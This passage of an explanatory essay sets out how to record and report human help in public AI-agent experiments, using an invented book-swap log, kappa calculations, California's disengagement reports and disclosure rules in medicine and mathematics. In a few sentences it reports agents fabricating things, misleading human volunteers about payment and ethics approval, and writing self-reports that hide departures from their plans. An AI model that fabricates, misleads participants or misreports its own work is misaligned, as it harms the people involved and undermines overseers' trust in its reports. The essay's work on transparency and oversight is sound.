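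A tenth field, the agent's latest stated plan, would help readers judge how much a suggestion changed. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics, recommends that records of human takeovers include both the action the robot proposed and the action that followed. For an agent that works through text, the stated plan is the equivalent of the proposed action. If the agent had already written that it would call the library, a viewer who suggested the call a minute later changed very little.

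Here is an extract from an invented log, in which an agent is organising a book swap.

| Time | Source | Channel | Asked | Content | Grade | Adopted | Milestone | Scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 June, 10:05 | Viewer 7 | Public chat | No | "The library lends out its hall." | 3 | Yes, 10:20 | Venue | 1.2 |
| 3 June, 11:30 | Operator 1 | Private message | Yes | "The library opens at nine." | 1 | Yes, next day | Venue | 1.2 |
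| 4 June, 09:00 | Operator 2 | Code change | No | A tool that counts sign-ups, added because the agent kept miscounting them | Aid for one obstacle | Yes, 09:15 | 20 sign-ups | 1.3 |
| 4 June, 11:10 | Viewer 3 | Email | No | "Hold an auction as well." | 3 | No | None | 1.3 |
| 5 June, 12:45 | Operator 1 | Phone call | Yes | Paid the hall's $40 deposit | 6 | Does not apply | Venue | 1.3 |

Someone who read only the public chat would see the first entry and miss the other four.

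### The counts to print beside a claim

Few readers will read a whole log, so a claim of success needs a few counts next to it. Suppose the book swap took place after 40 run-hours and drew 24 people.

| Count | Book swap | Claim it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Interventions per run-hour, by grade | Grades 1 to 3: 8, or 0.2 an hour. Grades 4 to 6: 2, or 0.05 an hour. Scaffold changes: 2, or 0.05 an hour | Autonomy |
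| Milestones reached without human-supplied steps | 2 of 5 | Autonomy |
| Longest unaided stretch | 9 run-hours | Autonomy |
| Suggestions received and adopted | 30 received, 6 adopted | Autonomy |
| Attempts and discarded runs | 3 starts, 2 discarded | Ranking, and any claim that the agent is reliable |
| Scaffold versions | 3 in the final run | Progress and ranking |
| Human working hours | 22 before the run, 8 during it | Autonomy and progress |
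| Actions needing approval | 20 requests, 2 refused | Autonomy |
| Share from staff, friends and regular viewers | 15 of 24 guests | Existence, if the claim is that an agent drew a crowd of strangers |

A milestone counts as unaided only if nobody supplied a step, a decision or an option that the agent adopted on the way to it, and no operator built an aid for it. *Physical AI* applies a similar rule to robots. If a person uses remote control to correct a robot's movement after it misses a mug, the whole episode counts as assisted, even if the robot then finishes alone. Operators should list the milestones before the run. Otherwise they could split an easy stage into five parts afterwards and report five unaided successes.

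The longest unaided stretch sounds impressive, but it grows with the length of the run even if the agent needs help just as often. If n acts of help fall at random over H run-hours, the longest gap without help will on average be

H / (n + 1) × [1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(n + 1)].

The book swap had 12 interventions and 6 adopted suggestions, so n is 18 and the expected longest gap is about 7.5 hours. The agent's longest stretch without help was nine hours, only slightly more than that. In a run three times as long, with help arriving at the same rate, the expected longest gap would be about 10 hours. The longest stretch therefore means little unless it is published with the length of the run and the number of acts of help.

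The number of attempts can also change a headline result. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes two runs of Google DeepMind's mathematics agent, Aletheia, on the same ten research problems, with a different base model in each run. According to most of the experts consulted, one run solved four problems and the other solved five. Together they solved six, the number in the paper's main table. Because the paper reports both runs, readers can work out that they should expect four or five from a single run. This openness is uncommon. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do science, warns that typical systems keep no record of the comparisons they tried and dropped.

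The record should split human working hours by purpose. *MatHarness* (2026), which describes an agent for materials research, separates one-time work on the agent's capabilities from the oversight that every run needs. For the book swap, the 22 hours of building could serve many later events, but each new event might need another eight hours of supervision.

A small team can manage with less. It should save every message and print five things:

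- the full text of every order, decision and act of work (grades 4 to 6)
- the number of starts and discarded runs
- the date of each scaffold change and the reason for it
- human working hours
- the share of the result that came from people the team already knew.

Anyone who doubts the claim can calculate most of the other counts later from the saved messages.

A complete list of human interventions can be short. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026) describes an agent that spent about ten weeks designing image-recognition models and ran roughly 100 experiments. The paper's table of every human intervention has nine rows, including the opening brief and the decision to stop. The other seven are interventions during the run.

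The table is a good model with two faults. It gives the phase of the project instead of a date, and some rows combine several changes. One row records that the agent was given access to research literature, required to use it and allowed to change code. Another includes a menu of five research directions, and the agent later tried versions of all five, an effect that Safdar and Saadeldin disclose.

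### Getting consistent grades

Operators have an interest in giving their own messages low grades, so other people should do the grading. Two people should grade the same entries separately, using written rules with examples and without knowing whether the run succeeded. If they often disagree, the rules are too vague for anyone to rely on the counts.

The percentage of entries on which two coders agree can be misleading, because when most entries belong in one category, even careless coders will agree most of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement. In the invented table below, two coders have sorted 100 messages into advice (grades 1 to 3) and direction (grades 4 to 6).

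| | Coder B: advice | Coder B: direction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Coder A: advice** | 70 | 8 | 78 |
| **Coder A: direction** | 6 | 16 | 22 |
| **Total** | 76 | 24 | 100 |

They agree on 86 messages. If each coder had handed out labels at random in the same proportions, they would have agreed on

0.78 × 0.76 + 0.22 × 0.24 ≈ 0.65

of the messages. Kappa is the share of the remaining room for agreement that they achieved:

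κ = (0.86 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65) = 0.60.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. At 0.60, the coders' rules work tolerably well, but the coders agree on only 16 directions and disagree about 14 other messages. The true number of directions could plausibly be from 16 to 30, so a report should print that range.

Directions are often much rarer than this. Suppose the coders agree on 94 pieces of advice and one direction. Of the other five messages, only coder A calls two of them directions, and only coder B calls the remaining three directions. The coders agree 95% of the time, yet kappa is only 0.26, because they can't reliably identify the messages that matter most. Printing the whole table lets readers see this. If the coders use all six grades, a weighted version of kappa can count confusing grades 4 and 5 as less serious than confusing 1 and 6.

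If a busy chat contains too many messages to grade, the coders can grade a random sample and estimate the rest. If 6% of 400 sampled messages contain advice that the agent adopted, the 95% interval runs from about 3.7% to 8.3%. In a chat of 10,000 messages, that is between about 370 and 830 such messages.

Random sampling often misses rare events. Tekofsky reports that AI Village's team reviewed 109,000 summaries of the agents' reasoning and found 64 cases in which an agent said it intended to make something up and then did. More than half the time, a random sample of 1,000 summaries would have contained none of them. One decisive hint in a chat of 10,000 messages is even easier to miss. Coders should therefore grade every operator message and everything that reached the agent shortly before each milestone, and sample only the rest.

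### Summaries as an index

Operators with months of logs often ask a model to summarise them. The summary is useful for finding the right day, but it shouldn't be the evidence for what happened that day, because it can contain errors such as the misdated offer of help in AI Village's timeline.

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026), a study of agents' accounts of their own work, recommends showing an agent's report alongside its plan and the log of its actions. When the agents departed from their plans, their reports tended to describe work closer to the plans than what they had done. Readers most need the log in these cases, because the report alone can hide the departure.

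The study also distinguishes claims about actions from claims about outcomes. "I emailed the library" needs a link to the email, while "The library confirmed the booking" needs a link to the step in which the agent read the confirmation. In the cases the researchers examined by hand, links for outcomes were often missing. A summary of a public experiment could include the same kinds of links and mark any outcome that nobody checked.

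People's summaries leave things out as well. Tekofsky writes that from July to September 2025 the Village's operators intervened only to give agents new goals or when agents seemed to give up or hit insurmountable technical problems. But Tekofsky also mentions, in the same retrospective, that during the agents' experiment on human volunteers in those months, the operators stepped in to stop the agents from misleading participants about payment and ethics approval. That was a good reason to intervene, but the summary leaves it out, whereas a log would have recorded the intervention automatically.

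### California's count of takeovers

California's experience counting interventions in self-driving cars is a warning against relying on one number. For years, companies testing these cars had to report the miles driven in autonomous mode and the number of "disengagements" each year. A disengagement was a switch out of autonomous mode because the technology had failed or safety required it, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

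Companies interpreted this definition differently. According to Jalopnik's *California's Autonomous Car Reports Are The Best In The Country*, the chipmaker Nvidia counted disengagements at the start or end of a drive, but Nissan did not. Cruise, which was then developing robotaxis, listed only those during "planned tests".

The count also depended on where the cars went. Jalopnik's *Cruise CTO Says Safety Reporting For Self-Driving Cars Is Broken* reports a complaint by Cruise's co-founder Kyle Vogt that companies chose easy routes for demonstrations to keep the number low. He added that test drivers sometimes took over out of caution or courtesy to other drivers when the car could have coped. Cruise had an interest in the matter, but the state's Department of Motor Vehicles agreed that nobody should use the reports to compare companies (Claims Journal, 2020).

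The same problem affects a public agent. Suppose it needs help once every ten hours on easy tasks and once an hour on hard ones. If it spends half its time on hard tasks, it needs 0.55 interventions an hour. If its operators cut the hard tasks to a tenth of its time, the rate falls to 0.19, even though the agent has not improved.

Cruise's own figures were hard to interpret for a related reason. VentureBeat's *California DMV releases latest batch of autonomous vehicle disengagement reports* gives one disengagement per 7,635 miles in the first half of 2019 and one per 20,110 miles in the second. Cruise attributed the change to both upgrades and new testing procedures, so the reports could not show how much the cars had improved.

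California abolished the reports in April 2026. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* states that the reports gave no meaningful insight into safety because they included precautionary and routine takeovers. Companies must now report takeovers that follow a system failure, along with hard braking during tests, total mileage and every time a driverless car gets stuck in a traffic lane. For a stuck car, they must state how long it was there, what they tried before a person moved it and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle. Most of these duties also apply to commercial fleets, which the old reports did not cover.

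The new rules are better because they attach a cause or a consequence to each event. One weakness is that the company usually decides whether the driver took over because of a failure or only as a precaution. The rules also haven't settled how to compare companies. Three months after they were adopted, Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) still found that inconsistent reporting left no common standard for judging safety claims.

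### Disclosure in medicine and mathematics

Medical researchers have to describe the people around an AI system because doctors decide what to do with its advice. CONSORT-AI, a 2020 guideline for reporting randomised trials, asks authors to name the system's version and describe how people handled its input and how its output contributed to decisions. DECIDE-AI, a 2022 guideline for early clinical studies, also asks about changes to the system during the study and cases where users did not follow its recommendations. These requests closely match the log's fields for scaffold version and adoption.

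Both guidelines apply to the content of a finished article. An author can satisfy an item with one sentence, and a journal editor can confirm that the sentence is there but not that it is complete. Trials of this kind also tend to measure how well doctors and the system do together, which is what a patient needs to know but doesn't show how much each contributed.

Mathematicians have gone further toward publishing the raw record. Feng and colleagues propose a "human-AI interaction card", a short table of who asked or contributed what, with a link to the original prompts and answers. The card for one arithmetic geometry paper lists three human questions and three fully correct answers from Aletheia, so an outsider can quickly see that people chose the questions and the agent supplied the mathematics.

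They also grade results on two scales. Autonomy is H (primarily human), C (collaboration) or A (essentially autonomous), and mathematical significance runs from 0 to 4. The second scale prevents the common mistake of assuming that any solution to an open problem is significant. Aletheia autonomously solved four of the mathematician Paul Erdős's problems that were listed as open, but the paper rates three of the solutions 0, for negligible novelty, and the fourth 1. The paper also reports the failures. Aletheia tried 700 problems and correctly answered the intended question in 13 cases, which is 6.5% of the 200 answers that experts could mark right or wrong and 1.9% of all the problems.

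The scheme has two faults that a public agent experiment should avoid. First, the people who built the agent assigned the grades, and they had a lot of discretion because level A requires only that no human intervention was "essential". Having two outside coders assign the grades would help. Second, the cards can make an exchange look simpler than it was, so the raw prompts matter more. Feng and colleagues describe the interactions behind their cards as clean enough to capture neatly, but elsewhere in the paper they call one of the same interactions too messy to replicate exactly.

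The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), endorsed by the International Mathematical Union, asks authors to include a section disclosing the tools and computing resources they used. It also warns that publicity about AI tends to undervalue earlier human contributions. Its disclosure rule addresses papers in which people might hide a machine's help. Operators of a public agent are instead tempted to hide human help, so their disclosure has to list the people who contributed.

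### Levels of autonomy and interruptions of coding agents

A single label such as "Level 3" means different things on different scales, although it would be easier to print than nine counts. In *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), level 3 is a collaborator whose output is always reviewed by a person. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), it is a system that chooses and runs its own experiments within a fixed question. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on building a mathematics and search model, uses level 3 for an AI that manages routine work but needs approval for consequential decisions.

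One label for a whole project also hides the differences between its parts. In *ZGCM-1*, contributors rated AI at level 4 for experimentation and deployment but at level 2 for designing the model's architecture. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) calls for AI companies' reports on automating their own research to give figures by type of task, because an overall percentage can conceal a line of work in which AI leads every task. In a public experiment, a grade for each milestone would show these differences. Readers of the book swap's record would see that the agent wrote the announcement alone but needed an operator to pay for the hall.

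Anthropic's study of Claude Code shows how hard it is to interpret even a well-measured count. Among the company's own staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Together, the two figures are decent evidence of progress, but the fall in interventions alone would be weak evidence because staff might have stopped watching.

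Users who interrupt an agent more often may still give it more autonomy. New users interrupted Claude Code in about 5% of its turns and experienced users in about 9%. But experienced users also let it work without approving each action in more than 40% of sessions, compared with roughly 20% for newer users. They had replaced step-by-step approval with occasional corrections. Users also interrupted for different reasons. About 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or a correction, while 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

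Approvals are an even weaker sign of human judgement. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who face constant requests stop paying attention to what they approve. Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) that an automated check would soon replace these requests for most subscribers. Human approvals would then fall sharply without any change in the agent's ability. An operator who approves 20 requests and refuses none may be reading them carefully or just clicking, so a report should state how many requests a person refused.

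### Ways to keep a count low

An operator who wants to report few interventions can send help by private message. Feng and colleagues note that OpenAI admitted using undisclosed human guidance to produce its solutions to the ten research problems that Aletheia also attempted. They work for a competitor, but the example shows that readers can't tell from a correct answer how much help went into it. Operators can reduce suspicion by sending every message through one channel that the scaffold records automatically.

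Operators can also help an agent by making fixes between runs. A claim that nobody intervened during a run should therefore give the number of discarded runs and scaffold versions in the same sentence. For example, "No interventions in the final run, after four discarded runs and six scaffold versions" is accurate, but the first half alone would be misleading.

Printing the full text of every message that contains an order or a decision is safer than splitting orders into separate entries. Splitting helps when one order contains many instructions, but someone has to decide where each instruction begins and ends. With the full text, a reader can see that the operator chose the venue, the date and the guest list in a single message.

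The most harmful way to lower the intervention count is to withhold help when the agent needs it. *Physical AI* cautions that fewer interventions may not mean improvement if failures increase. Suppose operators step in ten times one month and the agent completes eight of its ten tasks. The next month they step in twice and it completes three. Reporting only the interventions would make the second month look five times better. Publishing the failures and the hours lost would expose the decline, but it wouldn't help a customer whose order was delayed because nobody stepped in. Operators should mark interventions made for safety or legal reasons separately, so that they have less reason to avoid stepping in.

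### Cost, privacy and entertainment

Keeping this record should be manageable for a small team if the experiment is small. The book swap's log would contain 42 entries, for 12 interventions and 30 suggestions. Writing them at two minutes each would take 84 minutes, and two coders who each spend a minute on every entry would add another 84. The total is less than three hours, compared with 30 hours of other human work. The scaffold can fill in the time, source, channel and version automatically. For a stream with thousands of chat messages a day, full grading could take more work than the experiment, so the minimum set and a sample are a reasonable compromise.

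Privacy makes a full record harder to publish. A shop's log may contain a worker's attendance record or a customer's complaint, and people who chat with an agent may not expect anyone to study their words. Operators can replace names with codes and publish a sensitive message's grade without its text, but outsiders then have to trust the grade. Anthropic faced this problem with Claude Code, where privacy rules prevented its researchers from reading the sessions and Claude itself classified them. A small experiment can do better by letting one independent person read the private entries in confidence and publish how often the grades were right.

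Some operators will worry that a live log makes the experiment less enjoyable to watch. Viewers like to see an agent struggle, and a table of staff messages under the video reminds them that people are standing by. A live log could also affect the results, because an agent with a web browser might find it and read hints in it. Operators can avoid both problems by publishing the log after the run, provided that outsiders can tell nobody rewrote it in the meantime.

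### Checking the log against other records

Operators can show that they haven't altered their log by using a digital fingerprint, a short code that a program calculates from a file. Changing even one letter of the file produces a different code. The operators post a fingerprint of each day's log somewhere they can't edit it, then release the log when the experiment ends, so anyone can recalculate the codes and compare them. A match proves that nobody altered the entries after the fingerprint was posted, but not that the entries were complete.

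Outsiders can search the agent's published prompts for human messages that are missing from the log. The scaffold sends the model everything it receives from people, so any human message that reached the agent must appear in a prompt. This search would reveal a private hint, but not a phone call that an operator made to the library without telling the agent.

The surviving copy of the rules in *Gemini Plays Pokemon* includes Zhang's promise about interventions in the second run, but it dates from 12 June 2025, three weeks after that run began. It shows that Zhang had made the promise by then, but not that Zhang made it before the run.

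A public version history is useful because it stores each change to a set of files, so readers can see what a record contained at each point. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in mathematics, cites Aletheia's archive of prompts and answers as it stood on 2 May 2026. The survey notes that the archive had grown since its first release and that, according to the archive's own description, two of the outputs did not come from Aletheia. Someone who cited the archive without a date could credit Aletheia with material added later or that it never wrote. The dates in a version history are not proof by themselves, because the person who makes a change can set them. A copy held by an independent archive solves that problem.

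Payment records are the hardest for operators to rewrite because a bank or donation site keeps its own copy. Outsiders can use them to confirm how much money came in and when, and a donor's name may show whether a staff member gave the money. The records also show what the operators paid for. If the book swap's log left out the $40 deposit, the library's receipt would still name the person who paid it.
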